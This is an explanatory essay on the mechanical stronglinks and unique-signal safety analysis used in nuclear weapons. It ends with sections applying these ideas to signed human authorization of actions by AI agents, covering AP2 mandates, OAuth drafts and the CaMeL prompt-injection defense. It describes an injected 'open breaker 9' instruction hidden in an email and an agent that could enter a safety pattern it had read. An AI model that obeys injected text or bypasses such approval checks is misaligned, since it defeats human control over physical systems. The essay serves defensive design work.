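Sandia's engineers have kept stronglinks mechanical, although a small computer could compare 24 events with a stored list far more cheaply than a set of gears can. Plummer and Greenwood attribute this choice to the predictable behavior of mechanical devices, and Sandia Lab News' *Stronglinks* likewise says that mechanical parts are highly predictable in an accident.

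This preference exists partly because a computer would hold the pattern in memory, and a fault could send it out, whereas steel teeth can only block a wheel or let it turn. Software would also store the result of its comparison as a value, which damage could set to "correct" even if no comparison had taken place.

The computer would then have to signal a switch to open. If that signal were a simple voltage, a short circuit could supply it regardless of the result of the comparison. In a stronglink, the discriminator physically holds the energy control element in its safe position until the pattern is complete.

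Engineers can also crush, shake and heat a mechanism to study how its few critical parts respond. A damaged processor can end up in a vast number of states, most of which nobody has examined.

The mechanical approach is expensive. According to Sandia Lab News, the electrical stronglink for one submarine warhead has 250 parts of 180 kinds. Workers assemble stronglinks by hand, sometimes with tweezers under a microscope. Each extra part could also fail when the weapon has to work, and friction, wear and bouncing parts can interfere with the mechanism.

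### The first stronglink could try again

Besides A and B events, the resettable MC2969 accepted a reset event, which returned it to its safe starting position even after a wrong event had locked it. Mueller and colleagues trace this feature to delivery systems that required a way to reverse a decision after committing to it.

A single-try device gives an accident one chance to produce the correct sequence, whereas a resettable device may give a fault that lasts for weeks hundreds of thousands of chances. Mueller and colleagues write that the protection from a resettable device "can only be delay, not prevention".

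In an accident, a correct pattern in the middle of a long series of wrong ones could leave the switch enabled. The next reset would normally make the switch safe again, but enabling it might cut off its input, so no later reset could reach it. Designers had even built in similar cut-offs on purpose, to improve reliability.

The permitted probability per try therefore has to fall as the number of possible tries rises:

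permitted probability per try = permitted total probability × (time per try / 30 days).

The 30 days are how long an electrical fault might persist after crews load a weapon. Mueller and colleagues assume that the fault is present from the start and operates the switch as rapidly as possible throughout. They call these assumptions very conservative, and chose them so that the military would not need special operating restrictions.

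The analysts count one try as the shortest time in which the switch can accept a reset and a complete pattern. They do so because two effects of random resets roughly cancel. If resets arrive at random among the As and Bs, any new event could complete a correct pattern, which greatly increases the number of tries. But a random reset can also arrive too early and erase a correct beginning.

Cooper gives the MC2969 a Pcalc of 7.8 × 10⁻⁹. Suppose, for illustration, that one try takes ten seconds. There are 2,592,000 seconds in 30 days, which allows 259,200 tries. The total probability is then at most

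259,200 × 7.8 × 10⁻⁹ ≈ 2 × 10⁻³,

or about one in 500. The table compares this with balanced patterns under the same assumptions.

| Pattern | Pcalc for one try | Upper limit for 259,200 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced, 24 events | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 3 × 10⁻² |
| MC2969, 47 events | 7.8 × 10⁻⁹ | 2 × 10⁻³ |
| Balanced, 48 events | 7 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 2 × 10⁻⁹ |

A pattern of 24 events is adequate for a single try, but it could leave a 3 per cent chance of failure over a month of repeated tries. This is the main reason the MC2969 needed a longer pattern.

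The MC2969's pattern, in the last row, has 47 events but only eight runs, so it is far from balanced. A source whose events depend on one another can therefore reproduce it much more easily than a good pattern of similar length. Cooper calculates that a balanced pattern of 28 events would have the same Pcalc. Against this kind of source, the other 19 events only make up for the lack of balance, although they help against a random source. Cooper attributes both the pattern and the reset to operational constraints of the period.

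A probability of one in 500 is twice the looser target of 10⁻³ for a safety subsystem, and the switch would have to take about 20 seconds per try to meet that target. It also leaves no margin for the unrecognized weaknesses that led designers to allow a further factor of 100 to 1,000 for single-try patterns. However, the calculation combines a month of undetected faults with the worst possible bias on every try. A real fault might well repeat the same wrong sequence, and repeating it would not increase the chance of success. The result is best understood as a limit under severe assumptions, and the true value depends on how long a try takes.

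The mechanism's slowness contributes to safety. If an electronic comparator with the same pattern took a fiftieth of a second per try, a fault could cause about 130 million tries in 30 days. The upper limit would then reach 1 and give no assurance.

Later stronglinks avoid the problem by allowing only one try, but crews may still need to cancel a release. In some aircraft-delivered weapons, a buffer stores the intent signal and passes it to the stronglink only after the weapon has left the aircraft. If the crew cancels the release, another signal erases the buffer. Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that this departs from the ban on storing the pattern and makes the buffer critical to safety.

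### One stimulus, one event

All the probabilities for a pattern assume that each input moves the discriminator by no more than one position. If one B pulse could carry the toy wheel through both Bs in A, B, B, A, then A, B, A would be enough to enable it. A circuit that alternates between A and B would then succeed instead of causing lockup. The length of each run would add no protection, because only the changes between A and B would matter.

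Kenderdine reports that in some development units, the rotor bounced off its stop and moved the ratchet twice for one pulse, so engineers had to damp the wheel. Newer designs include small tabs that stop the mechanism from running on. Cooper extends the requirement to mechanical shock and electrical stress in an accident.

Some people at Sandia argued that a tendency to run on did no harm and might even be safer. They based this on counting combinations. A modern pattern has 12 runs, each one to four events long. There are 4¹² ways to choose the 12 lengths, the same as the 2²⁴ ways to choose 24 events from two types.

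Cooper answers this with a device whose motor keeps turning as long as the current lasts, so a long pulse counts as several events. The four pulse lengths don't occur equally often in a pattern, and an accident might produce the same imbalance. If it does, the worst-case probability for a pattern he examines is 2.5 × 10⁻⁷, about four times 2⁻²⁴. If each pulse length can also depend on the previous one, the probability rises to 2.1 × 10⁻⁵, almost 200 times the Pcalc of an ordinary balanced pattern, even though the number of possible combinations is unchanged.

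He also gives a mathematical example in which occasional run-on raises the probability above 2⁻²⁴, the limit for independent single events. The example refutes the claim that run-on can never do this, but it doesn't establish how much run-on would raise the probability in a given mechanism. He lists a more general proof as future work.

A motor of this kind can also stop partway. The discriminator may then have moved too far to accept a B but not far enough to register an A. The input was neither an event nor a non-event, so the analysis's three outcomes no longer cover every case. In 2002 Cooper wrote that all the piezoelectric motors proposed for stronglinks by then had these problems. This was awkward because designers were developing such motors, only eight millimeters across, to make stronglinks smaller.

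Kenderdine proposed a different kind of driver, a solenoid that would advance the discriminator once when the current started and again when it stopped. It would need half as many pulses and therefore half the time and battery energy. He argued that the pattern would be just as unique, because the number of possible combinations would stay the same.

That argument is flawed because successive events are not independent. If the start of a pulse is one event and its end is another, the next event a line can produce depends on whether the line already carries a voltage. Cooper analyzed a stronglink design from about 1990 that used rises and falls in voltage as separate events. For its pattern, Pcalc increased from 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ to 5.1 × 10⁻⁷, and the disadvantage grew when he allowed for longer dependence. The design never went into use.

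Cooper recommends making the two event types equally easy to produce, though he considers this helpful rather than essential. A driver that responds more readily to Bs might look safer, because an accident that favors one type is less likely to produce a balanced pattern. But a driver that makes one type very easy to produce is also more likely to run through several events of that type after a single stimulus.

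### Damage that makes the pattern irrelevant

An accident can also defeat a stronglink by damaging it or by giving electricity a way around it, so Cooper treats accidental generation of the pattern as one of three ways in which a safety subsystem can fail. Let I be the probability that an accident produces the correct information, E the probability that electricity bypasses the switch, and M the probability of a mechanical bypass. If the three are independent, the probability of at least one failure is

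1 − (1 − I)(1 − E)(1 − M).

For small probabilities, this is close to I + E + M. If E and M are each 3 × 10⁻⁴ and I is the usual Pcalc of 1.2 × 10⁻⁷, the total is about 6 × 10⁻⁴, and the pattern accounts for only 1/5,000 of it. Doubling the length of the pattern would make no noticeable difference, but halving E would reduce the total by a quarter.

In a real accident, the three failures may share a cause, such as a fire. Even then, the simple sum is an upper limit for one subsystem. But the calculation requires sound values for E and M, which have to come from tests and analysis of the hardware.

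### Later stronglinks

After designers settled on single-try switches with 24 events, most of the major changes to stronglinks concerned how energy passed through the switch and how much space the switch took up.

Plummer and Greenwood's 1998 paper dates the first generation of stronglinks to about 25 years earlier, in the early 1970s. (Sandia Lab News puts the first stronglinks in the 1960s, but the 1998 paper is more specific and agrees with other Sandia accounts of when work on unique signals began.) The resettable MC2969 responded to the crew's signal, and the single-try MC2935 to the flight signal. Both controlled sets of electrical contacts. When the contacts closed, energy could reach a capacitor in the firing system. The capacitor also served as the weaklink. In some weapons it was not close to the stronglinks, so a local hot spot might have damaged a stronglink before the capacitor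 failed.

Contacts were also vulnerable because a high enough voltage can jump across an open gap. The second generation, from the early 1980s, included a pair of magnetic stronglinks. They worked with a transformer, which transfers energy between two coils through a magnetic field. Its two halves stood on opposite sides of the barrier, and energy could cross only when the stronglinks moved pieces of ferrite, a magnetic ceramic, into place between the two halves. Kenderdine explains that no wire had to pass through the barrier, which removed a possible path for lightning. But the ferrite was hard to manufacture, and many pieces cracked.

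Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory developed a different second-generation device, the detonator stronglink, for accidents that might tear the firing system away from the explosive and expose the cables between them. A stronglink at the firing system could not protect those cables, so the detonator stronglink sat at the explosive and kept a small explosive pellet out of line until the correct signal arrived. The pellet also served as a weaklink in a fire. Two weapon types used this device together with an electrical stronglink in the firing system.

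Smaller devices became important after the Cold War, when the United States stopped introducing new weapon types and kept older ones in service. In 1998, the oldest of these weapons had no unique signal stronglinks and little or no room for them. Plummer and Greenwood describe two manufacturing methods that might help. One builds up metal parts in molds accurate to about two thousandths of a millimeter. Ordinary machining could shape a part's outline only to within about 50 thousandths of a millimeter. That was too coarse for very small gear teeth, because a little play between the gears causes a large error at that size.

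The other method uses techniques from computer chip manufacturing to form complete mechanisms from thin layers of silicon, which need no assembly. Sandia was developing a stronglink this way, with interlocking gears as the discriminator and a tiny mirror that would pop up to redirect light. The mirror avoided one of the method's main difficulties, since parts only a few thousandths of a millimeter thick were poorly suited to passing other forms of energy.

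These miniature versions were still in development in 1998. In October 2013, Sandia Lab News described larger stronglinks in the W76-1, a warhead carried on submarine-launched Trident missiles. One of the two controlled an electrical path and the other a magnetic one. The factory in Kansas City had just built its 1,000th stronglink for the warhead, and Sandia planned to include stronglinks in the modernized W88 warhead and B61 bomb as well.

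## What software checks of the signal add and what they endanger

Some aircraft-delivered weapons hold the intent signal in a buffer until after release, because a crew cannot close a single-try stronglink again in flight. If the crew opened it and then called off the release, they would have to land with it open. With a buffer, they can send a "resafe" signal, which makes the weapon replace the stored events with a harmless "safe" pattern.

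The buffer holds everything needed to open the stronglink, so Cooper wants designers to be as sure that it has been erased as they would be that a stronglink had returned to its safe position. Damaged memory tends to return to its usual contents, which may help a little because a buffer's usual contents should be the safe pattern.

The crew need to know what the buffer contains. Mueller and colleagues consider it reasonable to give the crew confirmation when they change the buffer's state, and to let them check it at any other time. Confirmation also makes the weapon more reliable. If a bad connection has altered one event in the signal, the stronglink will lock after release and the weapon will fail, but a crew who learn of the error before release can send the signal again.

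Software can confirm the signal only if some part of the system contains information that identifies a correct one. Storing a copy of the safe pattern does no harm, but storing the real pattern breaks the ban on pre-storage. Even if an accident never releases that copy, the check may allow an accident more than one try.

### Sending the signal back

The method Mueller and colleagues recommend needs no stored copy of the real pattern. When the crew ask for a check, the weapon reads the buffer and sends its contents to the console. The console keeps a permanent copy of the safe pattern, while the real pattern exists only on the separate key the operator used to enter it.

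If the echo matches the safe pattern, the console displays "safe". If it doesn't match and the key is out of the reader, the console displays "unknown" or "not safe", which means only that the buffer is not in the expected state. With the key in the reader, the console can also compare the echo with the real pattern and display "enabled" if they match. This comparison is for reliability, and designers may leave it out if they trust the reader and the channel. Cooper credits Jay Grear, an early contributor to the unique signal at Sandia, with the idea of comparing the echo with an inserted key.

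The rules for the echo are looser than those for the signal. Mueller and colleagues let the weapon pack all 24 events into one message because the message leaves the buffer instead of entering it. But a damaged network may route an outgoing message back in. A packed echo puts the whole pattern into the equipment between the weapon and the console, and if the crew then cancel the release, erasing the buffer does not remove copies left in that equipment. Sending one event per message would avoid most of this risk with little drawback.

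### A scrambled image

A common alternative, which Mueller and colleagues call "non-ideal", is the one-way transform. The weapon's processor scrambles the buffer's contents by a fixed mathematical rule and sends back the result. The crew or the console then compares it with the result the correct signal should give. Only that expected result needs to be stored, and it can be kept outside the system, for instance in a log book. Cooper designed the first such transform in the late 1970s. The B83 bomb and some later safety upgrades used matrix-based transforms, and the W89 warhead would have used one too.

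A small made-up matrix shows how they work. The processor represents each event as a bit, say 0 for an A and 1 for a B, so the toy pattern A, B, B, A becomes 0110. The matrix has a row of bits for each position in the pattern. The processor uses exclusive-or (⊕) to combine the rows for the positions that hold a 1. Exclusive-or gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they agree.

| Position | Row of the matrix | Row of the inverse |
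|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1011 | 1011 |
| 2 | 1110 | 0010 |
| 3 | 0100 | 1101 |
| 4 | 0111 | 1110 |

The pattern 0110 has a 1 in positions 2 and 3, so its image is

1110 ⊕ 0100 = 1010.

If the buffer held A, A, B, A by mistake, the image would be 0100, which differs from the expected 1010 in three of the four bits, although only one event was wrong. A stray copy of the correct image would not open the toy switch, because 1010 read as events is B, A, B, A, and the switch locks at the first B.

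Every pattern must have an image of its own, or a wrong signal could pass as correct. A square matrix that meets this condition always has an inverse, which turns the image back into the pattern. In the example, the image 1010 selects rows 1 and 3 of the inverse, and

1011 ⊕ 1101 = 0110.

These transforms are not one-way in the sense cryptographers now use. Cooper cites Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, whose 1976 paper introduced public-key cryptography, for the requirement that a one-way transform be easy to compute and hard to invert. But anyone who knows a transform's matrix can invert it by elimination, the method schools teach for solving simultaneous equations. For 24 events, this takes a computer only a few hundred simple steps.

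The transforms were a defense against accidents. The weapon does not contain the inverse transform, so an accident would have to create it and then apply it to the stored image. The first transform gave less protection against this than its designers wanted. Around 1980 Curt Mueller found a way to compute its inverse with operations similar to those of the transform itself, though more complex. Later matrices had inverses whose rows were quite different from their own.

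In the late 1980s, Cooper developed a transform that is harder to reverse because it uses the signal as an exponent. With the base 3 and the prime number 17, for example, the pattern 0110, which is 6 in ordinary notation, becomes 15, the remainder when 3⁶, or 729, is divided by 17. No simple matrix leads from 15 back to 6. Some modern cryptography relies on the same difficulty, but with far larger numbers. A 24-event signal has only 16.8 million possible values, so anyone who sets out to reverse a transform of it, however it is designed, can have a computer transform every value and look up the answer. This matters little for safety, since the pattern is usually unclassified.

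The risk of accidental inversion is harder to assess. Mueller and colleagues point out that ruling out every subtle route from the stored image back to the pattern is not easy. Cooper compares the problem to certifying a cipher without knowing all the ways to break it.

### When the answer is only yes or no

Even a perfect one-way transform would leave the danger of repeated tries, which depends on what the system does with the result.

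The transform of a 24-event signal has 24 bits. If the weapon returns all of them, the comparison can take place elsewhere. Some systems instead compared the transform with a stored image and returned a single monitor bit, which showed only whether the signal was correct. A crew can read one bit quickly, but Cooper considers this approach a significant safety risk. He says nothing in the communication channel should reduce the number of bits.

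Unlike a single-try stronglink, a transform doesn't lock after an error. A fault can feed it one wrong pattern after another, and it simply outputs "no" each time. If the accident has also connected the monitor bit so that a pattern reaches the stronglink only when the output is "yes", the stronglink never receives the wrong events that would have locked it, and the check has selected the right pattern from many wrong ones.

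More monitor bits make this accidental connection less likely, because every bit would have to be correct by accident. Mixing 0s and 1s in the correct answer also helps, because the same connection then won't work for all the bits.

Cooper compares three monitors for a pair of 24-event signals. Component designers gave him a very rough estimate of 20 milliseconds for each check, which allows about 1.3 × 10⁸ tries in a month. If each try has a probability p of producing the right monitor bits, the chance of at least one success in N tries is

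1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

| Monitor | Probability per try | Modelled failure probability in a month |
|---|---|---|
| 1 bit | 1/2 to 2/3 | about 1 |
| 24 bits | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ to 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ | about 1 |
| 48 bits | 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁴ to 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ to 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ |

Each range runs from Pcalc, or its equivalent for a single bit, to the higher figure from the rough guide for other kinds of dependence. With 24 bits, even the lower probability gives about 16 expected successes in a month, so at least one is almost certain. With 48 bits, the lower probability gives about one chance in 600,000 of any success in a month.

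Cooper warns that readers should have "no illusion about absolute quantitative accuracy", though he considers the comparisons meaningful. The upper figure for 48 bits, for example, depends heavily on the order of calculation. He applied the rough guide to the total for the month, which gives 1.4 × 10⁻⁴. Applying it to each try first, and then allowing for the number of tries, gives nearly 7 per cent.

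The comparison also depends on the model's doubtful assumption that the right monitor bits are equivalent to the right signals. This is correct for 48 bits, since each pair of signals has its own image, but not for fewer. If the system returns only part of the image, many wrong signals share that part, and any that got through would still lock the stronglinks. If it returns a verdict on the whole image, a true "yes" is as rare as the right pair of signals. By Cooper's lower figure of 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁴ per try, the chance of that pair turning up within the month is about two in a million.

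A prediction of near-certain failure therefore looks too pessimistic for two signals that the system checks together, but it is more plausible for one 24-event signal checked by itself. Under the worst-case assumptions, a fault would produce that signal about 16 times in a month, and safety would depend on the accident not having connected the monitor to the stronglink's input.

Speed matters here, as it does for a resettable stronglink. Each check would have to take about five minutes to keep the chance of producing a single 24-event signal below one in a thousand over a month. The old MC2969 stronglink also had monitor contacts, but Cooper says it worked so slowly that this kind of selection would take about a month to become a safety problem. Another remedy he suggests for electronic checks is to return the monitor bits in a form incompatible with the stronglink's input, such as light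 in an optical fiber.

In an earlier report, Cooper still accepts that "verification patterns", sent back to show the state of the buffer, can be compatible with acceptable safety in accidents if designers use them properly. How much risk a particular departure from the ideal method adds is less clear. In its summary of the 2003 study, Sandia National Laboratories mentions numerous unsolved mathematical problems whose solution could help assess that risk.

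### 429 tests and one flag

Defense contractors have also proposed software checks to make up for equipment that did not meet the requirements for unique signals. Cooper describes three such proposals, using a single example to represent them. All three failed because of essentially the same oversight.

In the example, the software had to pass 429 tests before it could send anything to the stronglink. A switch had to be in the correct position, the computer had to be in the correct phase of its program, and the message had to carry the right header and address. Most of the tests, 384 of them, checked the individual bits of the 24 events, each of which the system represented with 16 bits. A single failed test would block the signal. The designers assumed that an accident would pass each test with a probability of 1/2, independently of the others. The chance of passing them all would then be

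(1/2)⁴²⁹ ≈ 7 × 10⁻¹³⁰.

Every test relied on the same hardware flag bit. The processor put the value under test into a register called the accumulator, subtracted a reference value and read the flag. A flag of 0 meant that the values matched and the test had passed, and a flag of 1 meant that it had failed. If damage left the flag stuck at 0, all 429 tests would pass, whatever the values were.

Let q be the probability that an accident leaves the flag stuck at 0. If the designers' assumption holds the rest of the time, the chance of passing every test is

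q + (1 − q) × (1/2)⁴²⁹,

which is practically equal to q. If q is one in a thousand, so is the chance of passing. If q is as low as one in a billion, the chance is still more than 10¹²⁰ times the designers' figure. Another thousand tests that read the same flag would make no difference.

Cooper quotes a warning about such figures from the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Fault Tree Handbook* (1981), which calls results such as 10⁻¹⁶ or 10⁻¹⁸ absurd. According to the handbook, a number that low means only that the system will not fail in the ways the analyst considered. It will fail in some other way, with a much higher probability. A system's probability of failure can't be lower than that of its most likely path to failure. Once an analyst has calculated 10⁻¹³⁰ for one path, refining that figure is pointless, and the remaining work is to look for other paths.

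Cooper considers whether the software tests could add protection to a system that also has a proper unique signal and a stronglink. An accident would have to get past both the stronglink and the software to cause a failure, so the probability of failure is roughly the probability of getting past the stronglink multiplied by the probability of getting past the software. The unique signal and the stronglink make the first probability small. But Cooper finds it difficult to give any assurance that the second is below 1 in an accident, and if it is 1, the software tests do not reduce the probability of failure.

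The tests could also do harm. To check every bit of the 24 events, the software would need reference values for all of them, and those values would contain the pattern. Like any filter in the channel, the software would also stop wrong signals before they could lock the stronglink.

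## How a signature authorizes an action that an AI system initiates

A device that checks digital signatures does not need to store reference values that a fault could release. It holds only a public key, which is enough to recognize a valid signature but not to make one.

Suppose an AI agent, a program that uses a language model to choose and carry out actions, monitors an electrical substation. It finds that a transformer is overheating and asks to open breaker 7, which would disconnect the transformer. An operator sees the request on a separate display and, if they agree, signs it with a hardware key, a small device built so that the private key inside never leaves it. A verifier at the breaker then accepts or refuses the signed request.

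### From request to open breaker

The agent first asks the verifier for a nonce, a random number that the verifier will accept only once. It puts the nonce into a short statement:

| Field | Content | What the verifier checks |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Open | This signer may authorize this action |
| Device | Breaker 7 | The statement names this breaker |
| Nonce | A 128-bit random number | The verifier issued it and has not yet accepted it |
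| Expiry | Two minutes from now | The time has not passed |
| Signer | The operator's public key | The key is on the verifier's list |

When the operator presses the button on the hardware key, the key first hashes the statement. A hash function turns a message of any length into a number of fixed length, which is 256 bits for the widely used SHA-256. Changing one character of the message changes about half the bits of the hash. Nobody knows a practical way to find two messages with the same SHA-256 hash, so signing the hash is enough.

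RSA, one of the oldest signature methods, shows what the private key does. In a toy version, the public key is the pair of numbers 55 and 3, and the private key is 27. If the statement's hash is 7, the hardware key raises 7 to the power of 27 and divides by 55. The remainder, 28, is the signature. The verifier hashes the statement itself, then cubes the signature:

28³ = 21,952 = 399 × 55 + 7.

The remainder is 7, which matches the hash. If someone had changed "breaker 7" to "breaker 9" along the way, the hash might be 8, and the verifier would reject the command.

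Anyone who can split 55 into 5 × 11 can work out the private key from the public one. Real RSA keys use numbers of more than 600 digits, which nobody knows how to factor with existing computers. Many newer systems use elliptic curves instead, but the public and private keys have the same roles.

A valid signature proves only that someone used the private key on this exact statement. The verifier must also check the other fields to determine whether the statement permits this action at this breaker now.

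The signature never becomes invalid, since 28 will always be a valid signature for a hash of 7. Somebody who recorded the message could send it again next week, after a crew had repaired the transformer and closed the breaker. The nonce prevents this because the verifier marks it as used when it accepts the statement. The expiry time keeps an unused approval from staying valid for months, but only if the verifier has a reliable clock. Naming the breaker prevents reuse at breaker 8, even if the verifier there trusts the same operator.

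### One shared key, or a signed program

A message authentication code is a simpler alternative to a signature. The sender and the verifier share one secret key. The sender combines the key with the message to compute a short tag, often 128 bits long, and the verifier repeats the calculation and compares the tags. This method is faster and suits small devices.

But any device that can check a tag can also make one. A breaker that relied on tags would contain everything needed to authorize its own opening, and it would compute the correct tag whenever it checked a message. This is close to storing the unique signal in advance, which Sandia's engineers ruled out. A breaker that holds only a public key, by contrast, contains no valid signature until one arrives.

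In code signing, the message is a program. The publisher hashes the finished file and signs the hash, and a computer checks the signature before it installs or runs the program. One signature covers every copy, and there is usually no nonce, because people expect to run a program many times. An old version keeps its valid signature even after the publisher finds a dangerous flaw in it. Some devices therefore keep a version counter that can only increase, and refuse any version with a lower number.

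At the substation, code signing could protect the software of the verifier, the display and the agent. It could not serve as approval to open breaker 7, because the publisher signed the agent's program before anyone knew that the transformer would overheat. The same signed program may request to open breaker 7 after one set of readings and breaker 9 after another, so approving a particular action requires a separate signature.

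### Signed mandates for purchases

Designers have published similar schemes for real agents, mostly for purchases and access to online accounts. According to *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), a service should be able to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific person, and that the agent has permission for the action. The operator's signature shows permission, but the breaker would need a separate agent credential to identify which agent made the request.

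Google announced its Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025. The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* for version 0.2 calls the signed authorization a mandate. If the user is present, the agent assembles a cart and the merchant signs it, which fixes the items and the price. The user then sees and approves the purchase on a "Trusted Surface", an interface that must not use a language model. The resulting mandate contains a hash of the merchant's signed cart. A separate payment mandate contains the same hash, so a thief can't use that mandate to pay for something else.

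A hash doesn't conceal a message that someone can guess. A company that sees only the payment mandate could hash every likely cart and look for a match. AP2 therefore requires the data the merchant hashes to include randomness, which normally comes from the merchant's signature.

The user can also sign an "open" mandate, which sets limits, and then leave. In the documentation's sample, the agent may buy one pair of limited-edition shoes from a named shop for up to $200, and the mandate expires after an hour. The agent finds the shoes at $199 and signs a "closed" mandate for that purchase with its own key, which the open mandate identifies. The merchant receives both mandates, checks that they belong together, and tests the purchase against each limit. If the merchant's software doesn't recognize a limit, it must treat that test as failed.

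An open mandate for the substation might let the agent open one of breakers 5 to 8 within the next hour if a transformer exceeds a stated temperature. No person would then approve that specific opening. The verifier would need its own temperature reading, because otherwise the agent could supply the reading that makes its request acceptable.

These limits matter because AP2's designers assume that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a language model reads. AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* therefore treats every model and agent as a potential attacker and requires ordinary deterministic code to carry out all the checks. An agent that follows an injected instruction may still buy a poor product, but only within the signed limits.

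The protection against using one open mandate twice fits this view less well. AP2 requires the agent not to sign overlapping purchases, but payment companies don't have to reject them. The documentation suggests having deterministic code inspect each closed mandate before the agent's key signs it, which makes the protection depend on that code rather than on the model's behavior.

Even a well-designed verifier can make a mistake when several computers share the work. Suppose two purchases of $80 arrive at the same moment against a limit of $100. If each computer reads the remaining budget before the other reduces it, both purchases pass. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes work by Lan and colleagues that adds single-use enforcement to AP2 for such cases. The paper also proposes its own protocol, which checks an agent's authority against the same organizational record that governs human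 delegates. The protocol reserves part of the remaining allowance in one indivisible step, then issues a credential that works only once.

The user's approval is also reliable only if the screen accurately shows what the key will sign. In one of AP2's examples, the agent's request contains the text for the confirmation screen and the mandate for signing as two separate objects. They match in the example, but the interface would have to ensure that they always do. Likewise, if the screen at the substation shows the operator breaker 7, the key must not sign a statement about breaker 9.

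### Keeping keys and instructions away from the model

*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) adapts existing standards, chiefly OAuth 2.0, for AI agents' access to online services. Many websites already use OAuth to give an application limited access to a user's account without revealing the user's password. An authorization server issues a token that specifies what the application may do, and the service checks the token before carrying out a request.

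The draft forbids giving the language model access to the agent's credentials. A model that can't see a key can't use it or be tricked into disclosing it. The draft also requires credentials to expire and recommends that they expire soon.

Kasselman and his co-authors also write that an agent may pause and ask its user to confirm an action, but that the click alone must not count as authorization. The agent's own program displays the button and reports the answer, so the authorization server has to issue a grant, for example after it sends a notification to the person's phone. In the breaker example, the separate display and the hardware key serve this purpose.

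A general access token can also be too broad, because someone who finds a copy in a log file might use it for a different transaction or a larger amount. The draft recommends that services exchange the access token for a transaction token tied to the details of one transaction, so a token for breaker 7 would not work for breaker 9.

The draft leaves out of scope how a task in ordinary language is translated into specific requests for access. If the operator tells the agent to "keep the transformer safe", something has to turn that into a request to open breaker 7. A signature can protect the request once it has been made, but it can't show that the request was a sensible way to carry out the task.

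CaMeL, a 2025 design by Debenedetti and colleagues, addresses part of this problem. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a later paper that builds on CaMeL, describes how the earlier design divides the work between two language models. One receives the user's request and writes a plan as a small program. The other extracts information from untrusted material, such as emails, but cannot give the first model instructions. An interpreter runs the plan and labels each piece of data with its source and permitted readers. Before the plan uses a tool, a policy checks these labels and allows or denies the action.

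Suppose the agent at the substation reads a maintenance email that contains the hidden instruction "open breaker 9". The email can't add a step to the plan. If the plan already includes opening a breaker and takes the breaker number from the email, a policy can deny the action because the number came from an untrusted source, and the operator would never see the request.

Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a set of tasks for agents that face prompt injection. They reported that it solved 77 per cent of the tasks with provable security, while an undefended system solved 84 per cent. The security guarantee depends on the policies that people write. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) adds that the plans use a restricted form of Python, and that features inherited from Python make it hard to prove in advance where information will flow.

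A cautious designer would want both CaMeL, which controls how an agent arrives at a request, and a signature, which shows that someone approved the request and that nobody changed it afterwards.

### Where the standards stand

None of this was a finished standard in late 2026. AP2 was at version 0.2, and its development had moved to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets standards for signing in without passwords. An Internet Engineering Task Force working group had adopted the draft by Kasselman and colleagues and replaced it with its own version.

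In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was at an earlier stage. In February, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) outlined a possible NIST project. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). The web page of NCCoE, the NIST center in charge, titled *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still called the project "potential" and invited comments. (SI stands for "Super Intelligence", the page's term for AI.) In a post based on the responses, NIST says that many weaknesses in current agent systems have troubled identity management for decades.

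Official commitments on nuclear weapons call for human control but do not prescribe a technical method. The 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to start or end nuclear use. Britain and France joined the United States in a similar pledge that year. The US defense authorization act for fiscal year 2025 states as policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out a president's decisions on nuclear use. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. An arrangement like AP2's open mandate, in which a person approves only the limits and an agent later chooses the act, would be hard to reconcile with these commitments.

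### A much smaller number

A random guess at a 128-bit tag has a 2⁻¹²⁸ chance of being right. The table lists this alongside the figures for a balanced 24-event pattern.

| Source and target | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| Random events, 24-event pattern | 6.0 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Each event depends on the previous one (Pcalc) | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Cooper's rough allowance for other dependence | 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| One random guess, 128-bit tag | 2.9 × 10⁻³⁹ |
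| A billion guesses a second for 30 days, 128-bit tag | 7.6 × 10⁻²⁴ |

A random source is about 2 × 10³¹ times more likely to produce the pattern than a single guess is to match the tag. Nearly all of this difference comes from length. A single guess at a 24-bit tag would be as likely to succeed as 24 random events are to produce the pattern.

The tag also has an advantage that has nothing to do with length. An accident's biases might match a fixed pattern, but the correct tag depends on a random key, so a biased source is no more likely to produce it than an unbiased one, provided that the source has no connection with the key. (For signatures, "128-bit security" usually means that the best known attack takes about 2¹²⁸ steps. It measures work and isn't the chance of a lucky guess.)

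That proviso excludes some of the more likely accidents. A verifier that uses a shared key computes the correct tag during every check, so a fault could copy that tag to where the received tag should be. In a system that uses signatures, a single error might release an approved statement from a buffer, complete with its signature, so the fault would not have to produce 512 signature bits by chance. The nonce and expiry time would stop an old statement, but not one that the operator has just signed and then decided not to send.

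The figure also leaves out what happens after the check. Like the 429 software tests that all read one flag, a signature check ends in a single yes or no, which then has to operate the breaker. Suppose one accident in a million puts a voltage on the wire to the breaker's motor. The chance of an accidental opening is then at least

10⁻⁶ + 2.9 × 10⁻³⁹,

which is one in a million for all practical purposes.

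### A source that can read, compute and retry

The figures for the unique signal are calculated for a source with no information about the pattern, which is reasonable for a fire but not for an AI agent. If the toy pattern A, B, B, A protected breaker 7 and appeared in a maintenance manual, an agent with access to the manual and the input line could enter it correctly on the first attempt. Lengthening the pattern to 24 or 240 events would not prevent this. The probabilities in the table would no longer apply, and safety would depend on whether the agent tried to enter the pattern.

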